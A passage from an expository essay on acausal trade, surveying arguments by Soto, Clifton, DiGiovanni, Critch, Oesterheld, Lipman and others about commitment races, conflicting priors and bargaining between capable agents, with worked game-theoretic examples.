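If both drivers swerve, each gets 2. If only one goes straight, that driver gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both go straight, they crash and each gets −2. If they never meet, each gets 0.

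A driver might face one of two kinds of counterpart. A "reader" predicts the driver's policy and makes the best response to it. A "rock" goes straight whatever the driver does. Let r be the driver's prior probability that the counterpart is a reader.

A driver who looks first gets 1 either way, because a reader exploits it and it swerves to avoid a rock. A driver who commits to going straight gets 3 from a reader and −2 from a rock, so committing is worth

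3r − 2(1 − r) = 5r − 2.

Committing is therefore better if r is above 0.6.

Suppose r is 0.8 under A's prior and 0.3 under B's. A expects committing to be worth 2, so A commits. B expects it to be worth −0.5, so B looks first. When they meet, A gets 3 and B gets 1. Their priors differ greatly, but their policies happen to be compatible.

When A meets C, whose prior also puts r at 0.8, both commit, and both get −2 when they had expected 2. A and C assign r the same value but still disagree about conduct. A thinks C will probably respond to A's policy, but C's own prior leads it to ignore that policy.

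A common prior would limit how often commitments lead to crashes. A driver commits only if it puts the chance of a crash at 40% or less. If all drivers drew their beliefs from one accurate prior, at most 40% of commitments would end in a crash, and the average payoff from committing would be at least 1. If their priors differ, every commitment could end in a crash.

More thought does not clearly help. Soto points out that even a vague guess about what a counterpart will do is a crude simulation of that counterpart, and an agent may learn something from it that it will regret knowing. An agent that notices this might commit after a few seconds of thought, while its beliefs are still very poor.

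Soto argues that an agent cannot avoid the problem by learning everything first and only then deciding which information to use, because that decision faces the same problem. If it depends on everything the agent has learned, a counterpart can exploit that dependence, and if it does not, the agent is ignoring the information after all.

A reader of Soto's argument suggested, as a compromise, that an agent could update on its own calculations but not on its observations. Thinking would then never put the agent at a disadvantage, so it would have no reason to commit hastily. But it would lose in some cases. For example, in a version of the counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a distant digit of pi, it would refuse to pay once it had calculated the digit.

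Soto would adopt this rule if everybody else did. But an agent that expects others to yield to whatever they calculate has a reason to break the rule, and agents with different priors will disagree about how many others follow it. The proposal therefore depends on the kind of belief it was supposed to make unimportant.

All this describes what can happen, but Soto says little about how often it would. Most deliberation may be safe, and capable agents may notice this before acting rashly. Agents that commit blindly may also be rare. Soto compares them to gamblers who stake everything on one favourable bet, and suggests that agents who keep adjusting to others might last longer, though those agents could also be exploited and lose most of what they have. Soto thinks it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences will settle on a common degree of updatelessness and easily avoid such races.

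### One goal and two priors

Jesse Clifton argues that conflicting priors can cause trouble even after the parties have agreed on what to aim for. In Clifton's model, two designers with different goals each build an AI system to act for them. To avoid conflict, they agree on a welfare function, a measure of how good an outcome is for both sides together, and build their systems to maximise it. They still have to ensure that the systems use compatible strategies and priors. Clifton calls the task of choosing compatible priors the prior selection problem.

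Two systems that share a goal can still fail to coordinate if they disagree about the state of the world. In a constructed example, each system must choose project X or project Y without communicating, and a project produces something only if both choose it. X is worth 10 in one state of the world and 4 in another, while Y is worth 4 in the first state and 10 in the second. The first system gives the first state a probability of 0.7, so it expects 8.2 from X and 5.8 from Y, and chooses X. The second gives that state a probability of 0.3, so its expected values are reversed and it chooses Y. They produce nothing, although both maximise the same function and would prefer either project to nothing.

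In Clifton's example, one agent, Threatener, uses a threat to demand resources from another, Target. Some Threateners have committed to carrying out the threat and others have not, and Target cannot tell which kind it faces. If Threatener carries out the threat, both sides get their worst outcome.

Suppose that Target loses 30 if it gives in to a threat and 100 if Threatener carries the threat out. Target should give in if it thinks the chance that Threatener is really committed is above 30%. Threatener has committed, and it thinks a reasonable outsider would put that chance at 40%, so it expects Target to give in and makes the threat. But Target puts the chance at 20%, so it expects to lose only 20 on average by refusing. Target therefore refuses, and loses 100 when Threatener carries out the threat.

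If both had used 40%, Target would have paid, and if both had used 20%, Threatener would have expected a refusal and made no threat. In Clifton's model, the threatener never carries out a threat when the two sides share a prior.

Threatener would have kept quiet if it had known that Target's prior was 20%. The disagreement did harm only when one side assumed that the other agreed with it, as happened when A paid its $10.

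Both sides could report their probabilities and use the average, but Target would then have a reason to report too low a figure, so that threats against it look less promising. Clifton suggests that the designers could instead agree in advance on how to measure how well a probability fits the data both systems have observed, and have both systems use whichever probability fits best. This might work for designers who can meet, but agents in separate universes can't meet and have no shared observations of the conduct they disagree about.

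Rohin Shah objected that designers who can coordinate well enough to choose a welfare function could also give their systems identical priors, or build a single system together. On this account, a conflict of priors is one case of the broader problem of an agent not knowing who its partner is. Shah added that things should go fairly well if even one of the two agents knows its partner.

One reply to Shah was that designers may be able to agree on a few important matters but not on every belief that might matter in every encounter. This seems right for designers in contact with each other, but how serious the problem is for them depends on how much they can agree on. Acausal traders know their partners only by prediction, so Shah's diagnosis fits them well but his remedy is unavailable to them.

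Shah also doubted that two agents could each have a complete set of beliefs about the other, since A's beliefs about B would include B's beliefs about A, and so on without end. The reply was that agents can have such beliefs without a common prior if they agree on the set of possible worlds, including the possible states of each other's minds. This condition, which is close to common support, makes the disagreement well defined but doesn't settle it.

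### Why a costly fight can look worthwhile

In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni (2023) argues that very capable agents may still fight, because each has to choose a policy in advance, under uncertainty about its opponent, and the policy that looks best then may carry a risk of fighting. Some people find this hard to believe, since a fight wastes resources and both sides could do better by agreeing to its likely result without fighting. DiGiovanni accepts that, in hindsight, both sides would always have preferred some agreement to the fight, but answers that the objection confuses this with what looks best to each agent when it has to choose.

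DiGiovanni gives two sources of this uncertainty. The first is private information. For example, two agents could divide a pie according to each one's chance of winning a fight, but one may suspect that the other is exaggerating its strength and have no way to check.

Differing priors have a similar effect. In a constructed example, the winner of a fight takes a pie worth 100, and each side loses 10 by fighting. A thinks it would win with probability 0.7, and B thinks it would win with probability 0.6. A therefore expects 60 from fighting and B expects 50, so a settlement would have to give them at least 110 in total, but the pie is only worth 100. If both thought A would win with probability 0.55, they would expect 45 and 35, and both would accept any split that gave A between 45 and 65. When the two sides agree on the odds, their expected gains from fighting always add up to less than the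 pie.

The second source remains even if the agents agree on the odds. Many divisions are better for both than fighting, including one that gives nearly everything to A and one that gives nearly everything to B. Each agent can gain by committing to a large demand before it knows what the other will demand. If it waits to find out, it loses the chance to influence the other's choice.

DiGiovanni distinguishes this bargaining problem from the prisoner's dilemma, in which the players agree on the outcome they want to reach together and need only a way to make their cooperation conditional. More capable agents may well find such a way. In a bargaining problem, the obstacle is the other agent, whose capabilities may also be growing. DiGiovanni considers safe Pareto improvements, which are meant to make all parties better off however their bargaining turns out, the closest thing to a solution that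 greater capability might bring, but does not think they fully solve the problem.

A common suggestion is to make a fair demand and reject unfair ones, with a probability that grows with how unfair they are. In the Chicken example, a driver could respond to an opponent who goes straight by also going straight slightly more than 20% of the time. The opponent would then get slightly less than

0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2,

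which is what it could have had if both had swerved, so it would have no reason to go straight. The punishing driver pays for this. Facing an opponent who does go straight, it gets about 0.4 on average, instead of the 1 it would get by always swerving.

Punishing opponents is worth the harm to the punisher if they foresee the punishment and behave better. DiGiovanni asks why one should expect them to. The driver following this policy avoids making its policy depend on what its opponent demands, since that would invite exploitation. Its opponent may do the same. If so, the opponent goes straight regardless of the punishment, which then only makes both worse off.

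The policy would also work if practically all agents adopted it. DiGiovanni doubts they would, even if they shared a decision theory. They might still model the situation differently, attend to different evidence or approximate the ideal calculation in different ways. An agent learns what works in bargaining from the counterparts it meets or expects to meet, and these will differ between agents.

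*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (2026) offers some evidence on this from current AI systems. It covers more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models in game-theoretic scenarios. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a correlated copy of themselves, which suggests that their cooperation depended on correlation and not identity. But model families differed widely, and some reacted in opposite ways to the same instruction to be rational. A method calibrated on only 5 to 10 sample scenarios explained about half of the variation in new cases, and up to 70% for some models.

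These forecasts are fairly good for so little data. Acausal traders, however, have no sample of their counterpart's behaviour to calibrate on, and the opposite reactions to one instruction suggest that knowing a counterpart is rational may not help much in predicting what it will do. Chan, who wrote *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* (2025), made a related point in a comment on other work. Chan said that a language model inclined to superrational cooperation still needs other, possibly quite advanced, abilities before it can cooperate with different models at a distance. If it just expects them to reason as it does, they may exploit it.

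DiGiovanni also considers whether updateless agents could escape the race. They need not commit hastily, because they can act later on whatever a wiser version of their earlier self would have wanted. DiGiovanni grants that this could prevent careless commitments, at least for an open-mindedly updateless agent, such as a commitment made without knowing of a rival bargaining solution. But two updateless agents will each refuse to let the other's demand affect their own, since a wise earlier self would have wanted that too. They are then back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves. Each will go straight if its prior makes the other likely enough to swerve, and nothing ensures that they have the same prior.

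DiGiovanni expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, because more counterparts will accept a fair demand than an aggressive one. But he disputes confident arguments that capable agents are bound to avoid it.

### A proposed solution and its flaw

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argues that agents, including artificial superintelligences (ASI), don't need to hurry to commit. An agent should commit before it reads its counterpart's commitment, and before it has spent so much computing power on the decision that the counterpart can no longer work out what it decided. Both deadlines leave the agent plenty of time to choose a sensible commitment.

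It can also choose one that limits the damage if the two sides misjudge each other. In the post's example, two agents each commit to taking 51% of a pie without looking at the other's commitment. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%. It then destroys a further half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If each is left with x, then

x = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − x),

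which gives x = 47. The demands overlapped by two points, and each side ends up three points below an even split.

The extra punishment makes high demands risky. If each agent only cut the other down to 49%, either could demand 70% without losing anything. It would get 70% from a counterpart that asked for 30%, and otherwise 49%, the same as a modest demand would have brought.

Under the same rule, each side gets less as the overlap grows. If each side demands 50 + d percent, each is left with 50 − 3d percent. Demands of 55% leave each with 35%, demands of 60% leave each with 20%, and demands of about 67% leave each with nothing.

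In the division of 100 units above, where A demands 62.5 and B demands 50, the rule leaves A with 37.5 and B with 25. Either agent would have done better by accepting the other's demand, which would have given A 50 or B 37.5. But both are far better off than in the war that left them at −50. The post's author expects superintelligent agents to predict each other's biases and make demands that nearly match. Agents whose priors differ sharply are least likely to manage this, so the method works best when the disagreement is mild.

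The author soon became less confident, at first because an agent might accidentally imagine its counterpart too accurately before it had finished committing. At that point the author put the chance that the solution works at 75%, but three days later reported a possibly fatal flaw.

The flaw concerns "rocks", agents that issue an ultimatum and do not respond to what others do. Suppose an agent adds an exception to its commitment: it will yield to any rock that became one before learning of the exception. In Chicken, the agent gets 1 if it yields and −2 if it crashes. The exception does not seem to encourage anyone to become a rock, because it excludes anyone it influenced. Every agent therefore has a reason to add it. But if every agent does, those that became rocks without knowing about the exception benefit, and the race to commit may begin again. The author now claims only that the method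 can stop a small overlap between demands from growing into a disaster.

A commenter had offered a different reason to refuse such ultimatums. The rock can no longer choose, so refusal cannot change its behavior, but it does punish the earlier decision to become a rock. If agents generally refuse, that decision is no longer worthwhile, and fewer agents make it. The author first thought such deterrence impossible, because a simple mind could not simulate a complex one and so could not foresee the refusal. The author later allowed that a complex agent may decide by simple rules, some of which a much simpler agent could predict.

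## The view that capable agents will find common ground

If even complex agents decide by simple rules, distant agents may be able to work out each other's rules by reasoning alone. Several writers hope that such reasoning could bring capable agents close enough to agreement to trade, even if they start from different priors. Some of their proposals make a counterpart's conduct easier to predict, while others are meant to make it matter less which counterparts exist.

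### Why information need not hurt

The case for commitment races assumes that an agent can lose by learning about its counterpart. In his reply to Soto, Yudkowsky argues that this doesn't happen to updateless agents, because they can still do what they would have done without the information.

In Chicken, a driver who cannot see the other car has two policies, going straight and swerving. A driver who can see it has four: always go straight, always swerve, do what the other car does, or do the opposite. These four include the original two, so by the driver's prior, the best of the four can't be worse than the best of the two.

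This reasoning fails if someone punishes the driver just for having looked. Yudkowsky acknowledges this, but says that anyone who did so would lose some of their own value and should not be able to gain by it. A commenter went further and attributed commitment races to agents reasoning badly, by treating accurate information about others as a hazard. On this view, updateless agents would not have such races.

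Yudkowsky seems right that looking is harmless in itself. A driver who will go straight regardless is no easier to exploit after seeing the other car, as long as the other driver can predict this. But Soto's trade-off remains, because the driver still has to use a prior to choose one of the four policies. Two drivers with different priors can still crash, even if neither loses anything by looking.

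### Agreement by proof

If two agents try to predict each other by simulation, A simulates B simulating A, and so on without end. Critch (2023) argues in *Acausal normalcy* that agents can avoid this by writing proofs about each other. A finite proof can cover the other agent's reasoning without reproducing it step by step.

He recommends a result called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement "A and B both cooperate", and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose each agent cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning "if x is provable, then x is true". The argument takes six lines:

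1. If x is true, then □x → x is true as well.
2. So if x is provable, □x → x is provable.
3. If □x → x is provable, both agents cooperate, by their own rule, so x is true.
4. From lines 2 and 3, if x is provable, then x is true.
5. Line 4 is the statement □x → x, and the agents have just proved it, so it is provable.
6. From lines 3 and 5, x is true: both cooperate.

This handles disagreement about conduct much better than a forecast does. If A knows B's program and finds such a proof, A no longer has to estimate how likely B is to return the favour. But A has to know the program first, and line 3 depends on both agents following the rule.

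The proof does not help resolve disagreement about which agents exist. A can prove that a certain program repays favours without learning whether anything runs it. B can prove that a different program takes favours and returns none. Both proofs are correct, but A and B can still disagree about which program is common.

A reviewer of Critch's post also doubted that proofs are the right model of acausal trade. Searching for proofs is intractable in general, and nobody knows how to extend the argument far beyond simple programs playing a prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer still expected there to be some other mathematical justification for superrational cooperation.

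### Trading with a whole population

Besides proof, Critch proposes that a civilisation should work out what the whole population of civilisations would value and produce that, because he thinks trading with one counterpart at a time is inefficient. Many others would then reward it at the same time. Civilisations could also agree on norms, and each would have some influence over which norms prevail, for example by refusing certain kinds of trade.

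His main candidate is respect for boundaries, such as skin, a fence, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. On the largest scale, a civilisation would need some form of consent from another before visiting it or filling its region with copies of itself. Boundaries are easy to notice, so agents who think about norms separately may well settle on the same norms.

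An agent that deals with a population avoids much of the uncertainty it would face with particular counterparts. Suppose A considers 1,000 possible civilisations and gives each an independent probability of 0.1 of existing. A doesn't know which ones exist, but it expects about 100 and can be almost certain that the number is between 70 and 130.

Pooling doesn't remove disagreement. If B gives each civilisation a probability of 0.01, B expects about 10 and is almost certain that there are fewer than 25. Pooling has made both agents more confident, but their estimates still differ by a factor of ten.

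Agents can share a norm despite some disagreements of this kind. If A thinks that 80% of civilisations endorse a norm and B thinks that 60% do, both will conclude that the norm has majority support. The disagreement causes a problem only if B's figure is below 50%, or if following the norm requires so much sacrifice that the exact figure matters. Critch's proposal therefore works best for norms that nearly every plausible population would endorse.

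Those norms are hard to identify. The reviewer pointed out that most civilisations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason nobody on Earth has thought of, in which case there would be a norm against them. Another commenter suggested that much of the population may consist of AI systems that other civilisations created by accident, with unintended goals. A prior based on human history would describe such a population poorly.

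The norms also depend on whose endorsement counts. A commenter on *Acausal normalcy* supposed that the cooperators are everyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and follow them, which excludes anyone who tries to exploit them. Agents who disagree about who does this will then disagree about who the cooperators are. Someone else wondered about the set of all programs in a simple programming language, where programs that trade successfully might be very rare and programs that mistakenly trade with partners who don't exist might vastly outnumber them.

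One commenter asked why civilisations would need norms at all when they could merge their utility functions and maximise the result. Critch replied that they would first have to agree on how to merge the functions. They might add them or multiply them, as in Nash bargaining, and they would have to guard against agents that exaggerate their preferences to get a larger share. He also doesn't expect AI systems to discover and obey the norms automatically.

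### Contracts and simple programs

A contributor to LessWrong suggests that distant agents could share a small computation, called a contract. Each agent gives the contract some influence over its behaviour before knowing what the contract will recommend. Because the agents all run the same computation, they get the same result, just as everyone who adds 23 and 17 gets 40. Laws and social norms coordinate people in a similar way.

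Agents who can't communicate would have to find the same contracts independently. Proponents suggest they could find them in algorithmic priors, which describe possible worlds by the programs that generate them and usually favour short programs.

A sceptic in the same discussion asked how anyone could tell that a huge, messy agent elsewhere would follow a contract. The reply was that the contract itself has to handle this by reasoning about the whole class of agents that might use it. It might need only a rough estimate of how many there are, but even that requires a prior over agents. If the prior is built into the contract, everyone who runs it will get the same answer, though agents with very different priors may see no reason to adopt it.

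*Who's afraid of acausal trades* argues that choosing a policy updatelessly is the best way to use coordination that already exists, such as that between one agent's selves in different possible situations. It does not help establish coordination between agents who had never thought about each other.

Another problem is that algorithmic priors depend on the programming language. A simple version gives an n-bit program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, but a program's length varies between languages. Suppose language P has a short instruction for returning a predicted favour, and language Q has a short instruction for maximising one's own payoff. Two possible agents, a Repayer and a Taker, might then compare as follows.

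| Possible agent | Length in P | Weight in P | Length in Q | Weight in Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayer | 6 bits | 1/64 | 11 bits | 1/2,048 |
| Taker | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 7 bits | 1/128 |

In P the Repayer is 16 times as probable as the Taker, and in Q the Taker is 16 times as probable as the Repayer. Suppose two traders are sure that their counterpart is one of these two. A trader loses 2 by doing a favour and gains 10 if the favour is returned. The trader who uses P expects a return of 16/17 × 10, or about 9.4, and does the favour, while the trader who uses Q doesn't, because the expected return of about 0.6 is less than 2.

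Such priors can differ only by a limited factor, because one can write an interpreter for any general-purpose language in any other. Switching languages therefore adds at most the interpreter's length to the shortest version of a program. If the interpreters are 20 bits long, the weights that two priors give a program differ by a factor of at most about a million. Enough shared data would outweigh this difference, but acausal traders have no such data.

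Capable agents might prefer very simple languages with short interpreters between them, and their disagreements would then be small. Agents who disagree more can still trade if the trade is valuable enough. If the returned favour were worth 40, the trader who uses Q would expect about 2.4 and would take part too. An agent could average over many languages, but it would have to choose weights for them, and another agent might choose different weights.

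### Choosing before knowing one's own side

Agents may also disagree because each knows its own situation and wants terms that suit it. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) argues that all cooperators should maximise the same weighted sum of their utility functions, with weights that give everyone the same expected gain. Because the right weights depend on what the agents know when they set them, he considers "updateless weights", which agents fix before they learn who will benefit.

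In his example, two agents will each control part of a distant machine that makes only one flavour of cake. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 has the opposite taste. Each can send itself some cake or send the other agent 20% more. On the first day they don't know which flavour the machine makes, and on the second day they find out.

Suppose each agent can send either 1 unit of cake to itself or 1.2 units to the other agent. A unit is worth 2 to an agent that prefers its flavour and 1 to an agent that doesn't. The table shows the results for agent 1, and agent 2's results are the same with the flavours reversed.

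| Plan | Strawberry machine | Vanilla machine | Expected at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sends cake to itself | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Both send cake to whoever prefers the flavour | 4.4 | 0 | 2.2 |

On the first day, both agents prefer the last plan. If the machine turns out to make vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing from it and would rather switch to sending cake both ways, but an updateless agent 1 keeps to the plan.

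Oesterheld doubts that the weights would shift much in practice once agents had accounted for a few basic factors. To justify a large change, an agent would need broad and reliable knowledge of the decisions other cooperators face throughout the multiverse, because an agent that loses in its own universe may be gaining in others. He still thinks it would be better for people to become updateless before they learn anything that could change the weights.

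The calculation assumed that both agents thought the two flavours equally likely. If agent 2's prior probability of a vanilla machine is only 0.25, agent 2 expects 0.25 × 4.4 = 1.1 from the last plan and 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.25 from sending cake to itself, so it refuses. Although neither agent knows which flavour the machine makes, they have no agreed odds from which to set the weights.

Lukas Gloor discusses the same idea in *Commenting on MSR, Part 2*, a Center on Long-Term Risk post about multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR), Oesterheld's name for his scheme. In Gloor's example, two brothers share a pizza and one is much hungrier. They might ordinarily take half each. But if they had made a rule before knowing who would be hungrier, a rule giving the hungrier brother more would have been better for both.

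Say there are eight slices, and each is worth 3 to the hungrier brother and 1 to the other. An even split is worth 12 to the hungrier brother and 4 to the other. If the hungrier brother gets six slices and the other gets two, the split is worth 18 and 2. If each brother is equally likely to be the hungrier one, the uneven split is worth 10 to him on average, and the even split is worth 8.

Gloor calls such an arrangement an updateless compromise, and is sceptical about using it between universes because there is no obvious moment from which to judge it. One could go back to when an agent first understood enough decision theory to see the benefits, or to a "logical prior", which the agent would hold before working anything out. Unless one goes back as far as the logical prior, he sees no true original position, because even someone who has barely considered the matter will have a rough idea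 of whether their values would do well.

If an agent commits because it has even a rough sense that it will be on the winning side, it can't expect agents with the opposite sense to commit as well. The trade depends on a link between the agents' decisions, and small asymmetries like this can break it. Gloor would accept a weaker policy, under which an agent honours a commitment it never made if further thought shows that it would have been rational to make it.

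Even an agent that goes all the way back to a logical prior, setting aside everything it has observed or worked out, still starts from its own prior rather than a neutral one. Its list of possible counterparts also gets longer, because it now includes agents that a little more thought would show to be logically impossible. Armstrong raised both difficulties about deals that agents make before any of them exists, asking how the agents could share a prior and how much effort they must make to avoid dealing with impossible partners. When agents disagree about who exists, reasoning from this far back may be worse than reasoning from a later standpoint.

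### Partners who come to mind

Owen Cotton-Barratt notes that it is very hard to judge how likely different worlds are, or how likely agents in them are to think of this one. He therefore suggests that agents trade with counterparts in scenarios that easily come to mind.

Suppose A can help B. A can easily imagine the reverse scenario, in which A′ needs help and B′ can give it. If B′ can just as easily imagine A's situation, then A can help B while B′ helps A′. A cares about A′, who resembles it, and B′ cares about B for the same reason. The result is close to the rule of treating others as you would like them to treat you.

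Neighbours can imagine changing places with each other more easily than people from very different communities can, so they can be more confident that a trade between them will work. Cotton-Barratt thinks this might explain why people feel less obliged to those further away from them.

A commenter objected that nobody can trade with a figment of their own imagination. Cotton-Barratt replied that in a large enough multiverse, people much like the imagined ones really exist, and that even setting that aside, acting as though one were trading with imagined partners may be a manageable way to trade with real people who do the same.

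Another commenter asked what an early nineteenth-century slave owner should imagine, since there was no plausible world like his but with owner and slave swapped. Cotton-Barratt agreed that such cases are harder to imagine, which makes people less confident and less willing to trade. He added that the reversal need not be exact, because the owner could trade with a scenario in which the slave had some other kind of power over him.

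The proposal helps two similar agents choose the same trade from a huge number of possibilities. It also helps with disagreement about what B′ will do, if B′ thinks enough like A for A to predict B′ from its own reasoning. But what comes to mind depends on an agent's body, history and culture, and a very different agent may never think of the scenario that seems obvious to A. A scenario can also be easy to imagine but rare, so two agents may settle on the same imagined partner and still disagree about whether it exists.

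### What a common prior rules out

Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that a shared prior is in one respect a surprisingly weak condition, although it has looked strong and unlikely so far. First-order beliefs are about the world, second-order beliefs are about the others' first-order beliefs, and so on. The theorem starts from any situation in a model with finitely many states, where the agents have different priors but common support. For any finite number N, there is another finite model, with a common prior, that contains a situation in which all the agents' beliefs up to order N are the same as in the original.

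In Lipman's example, an asset is worth 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2. Its owner, player 1, gives state 1 a probability of 2/3, and player 2 gives it 1/3. Player 1 therefore values the asset at 4/3 and player 2 at 5/3, so both expect to gain from a sale at 3/2. This is common knowledge, meaning that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on. By a well-known theorem, this could not happen if they had a common prior and were both risk-neutral.

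The same beliefs can still arise, up to any finite order, from a common prior and different information. For N = 2, there are four copies of each state, 1a to 1d and 2a to 2d, and both players initially consider all eight equally likely. Each player then learns only which of three groups contains the true state.

| Player 1's groups | Probability of state 1 | Player 2's groups | Probability of state 1 |
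|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, 1b, 2a | 2/3 | 1a, 2a, 2b | 1/3 |
| 1c, 1d, 2b | 2/3 | 1b, 2c, 2d | 1/3 |
| 2c, 2d | 0 | 1c, 1d | 1 |

Suppose the truth is 1a. Player 1 learns that it is 1a, 1b or 2a, and gives state 1 a probability of 2/3. In all three cases player 2's probability would be 1/3, so player 1 is certain of player 2's belief. Player 2 is certain of player 1's belief for the same reason. The first two orders of belief therefore match the original example.

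The third-order beliefs do not match those of the original players. Player 1 thinks the truth might be 1b, in which case player 2 would think it might be 2c, where player 1 would be certain of state 2. The original players have no such doubts. Adding more copies moves the first mismatch to a higher order but never removes it.

Agents who can reason about each other only to a finite depth can each treat the other's opinion as if it came from the same prior and different information, which makes different priors look less strange. But that information is made up to fit their beliefs. Neither agent has it or could share it, so it gives them no way to agree.

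Lipman also warns that agents can behave very differently in two situations even when their beliefs in the two match to a high order. In the new model, his players would both know that they gain from the sale, and know that they know it, through many levels, but this would not be common knowledge. With infinitely many states, it is also necessary that the probabilities different agents give to ever more remote states don't shrink towards zero at different rates. A prior over all programs covers infinitely many possibilities, so the finite theorem does not apply to it directly.

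The exception for common support matters more for acausal trade. Suppose A believes that B exists and that B gives A's existence a probability of exactly zero. No common prior can produce this belief. Such a prior would have to give a nonzero probability to a world in which A exists and B rules A out. But if B updated the same prior in that world, B would give A's existence a nonzero probability too.

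If B instead gives A's existence a probability of one in a billion, the contradiction goes away. A very low probability therefore differs in kind from a probability of zero, even though B might behave the same way under either in most situations. The same distinction applies to conduct, since B may think it very unlikely that agents of A's type return favours or rule it out completely.

The difference between a tiny probability and zero also affects whether trade is possible. Suppose B loses 2 units of value by doing A a favour, and B thinks that, if A exists, the probability of A helping B is 0.8 higher when B does the favour. If B gives A's existence a probability of one in a million, B gains by doing the favour when A's help is worth more than 2.5 million units. If B gives it a probability of zero, no benefit is large enough, and by Bayes' rule no evidence to which B gives a nonzero probability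 can ever raise B's probability that A exists.

Algorithmic priors are useful here even though they depend on the choice of programming language. Any program that can be written in one general-purpose language can be written in another, so it gets some weight in both. Two agents who used such priors might disagree enormously about how likely a counterpart was, but neither would rule out one that some program describes.

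### Whether ability helps

Yudkowsky's side is also confident because it expects superintelligent agents to manage many things that look impossible to people. Soto agrees about tasks whose difficulty stays the same as the agent improves, such as beating a human at Go. Beating a copy of yourself at Go is different, because the copy improves whenever you do. The exception would be if Go had a winning strategy simple enough for some program to carry out.

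Soto thinks that reaching a Pareto-optimal bargain is more like playing against a copy. As agents become more capable, they find more reliable ways to coordinate, but they also find cleverer ways to get a larger share for themselves, which each sometimes has a reason to use. Their ability to coordinate might grow much faster than their ability to take advantage of each other, so that they would cooperate easily beyond some level of capability. Soto replies that this is an additional assumption and doesn't follow from high intelligence alone.

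## The view that different priors can be bargained over

A difference between priors can give agents something to trade, although the views so far treat it as an obstacle to trade that agents have to reduce or work around. Two agents who disagree about which worlds are likely can each make concessions in the worlds they think unlikely, and both can expect to gain.

In a constructed example, there are two possible worlds, W1 and W2, and each holds one unit of a resource that A and B both want. A assigns probability 0.8 to W1 and 0.2 to W2, while B assigns the reverse. If they split the resource evenly in both worlds, each expects 0.5 units. If instead A gets the whole unit in W1 and B gets the whole unit in W2, each expects 0.8 units by its own prior.

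This gain comes entirely from A and B's different priors, under which their expected shares add up to 1.6. If they had the same prior, their expected shares would add up to 1 however they divided the resource, so neither could gain without the other losing.

Opportunities like this are common. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* (Hellman 2007) describes a result that Stephen Morris, Dov Samet and Yossi Feinberg proved independently. Agents' beliefs can come from a common prior only if there is no bet from which every agent, whatever it has learned, expects to profit. Hellman adds that beliefs that fit a common prior are extremely rare unless two players' information divides up the possibilities in a particular way.

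### The shifting-weights theorem

The economist John Harsanyi proved that if an agent acts for several parties with the same beliefs, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) derives the rule that must replace this one when the parties' priors differ.

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) illustrates the problem with a cake. Alice and Bob have a robot that will look at the cake and then either cut it in half or give all of it to one of them. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it will be red and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each would then expect a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27,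 more than the 20 from sharing.

A robot with fixed weights cannot do this. If the weights add up to 1, Bob gets the whole cake when Alice's weight is below one third, Alice gets it when hers is above two thirds, and the robot cuts it in half when hers is in between. The colour can matter only as a tiebreaker when her weight is exactly one third or two thirds, and even then Alice and Bob could not both expect 27.

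The general rule lets the weights change. Let h be the history of what the robot has observed and done so far, and let Pᵢ(h) be the probability that party i's prior gave to those observations, given the robot's actions. If a policy is Pareto-optimal, there are starting weights wᵢ such that the robot always chooses the action a that maximises

Σ wᵢ × Pᵢ(h) × Eᵢ[Uᵢ | h, a].

The last factor is the utility that party i expects from the action after updating its own prior on h. The robot therefore judges each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and gives party i a weight of wᵢ × Pᵢ(h) after history h. A party gains weight relative to the others if its prior predicted the observations better than theirs did.

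Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights of 0.5 each and the cake is red. Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 0.45 × 30 = 13.5, while cutting it in half scores 0.5 × 20 = 10, so Alice gets all of it. If the disagreement had been milder, with each only 60% sure of the colour, the weights would still have changed, but the scores would have been 9 and 10, and the robot would have cut the cake in half, as it would have with the starting weights.

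The proof uses only basic geometry and Bayes' rule. Each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are the two parties' expected utilities, each calculated from that party's own prior. The robot can choose between policies at random before it starts, so these points fill a region with no dents or holes. At any point on the region's Pareto-optimal edge, one can draw a straight line that touches the region without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives weights w₁ and w₂ for which the policy at that point maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].

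The same weighted sum is the expected utility of a single agent whose situation depends on a hidden coin toss. With probability w₁, the agent is in a world that works as party 1 believes, and it wants what party 1 wants. With probability w₂, the same holds for party 2. The agent's best policy is therefore also the policy that the two parties want. After the agent makes observations h, Bayes' rule makes its probability of being in party i's world proportional to wᵢ × Pᵢ(h), which is party i's shifting weight.

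If the parties share a prior, Pᵢ(h) is the same for both and drops out, leaving Harsanyi's fixed weights. In a 2020 interview with Daniel Filan, Critch said that Harsanyi's theorem implicitly relies on shared beliefs, because it assumes that everybody has access to the facts.

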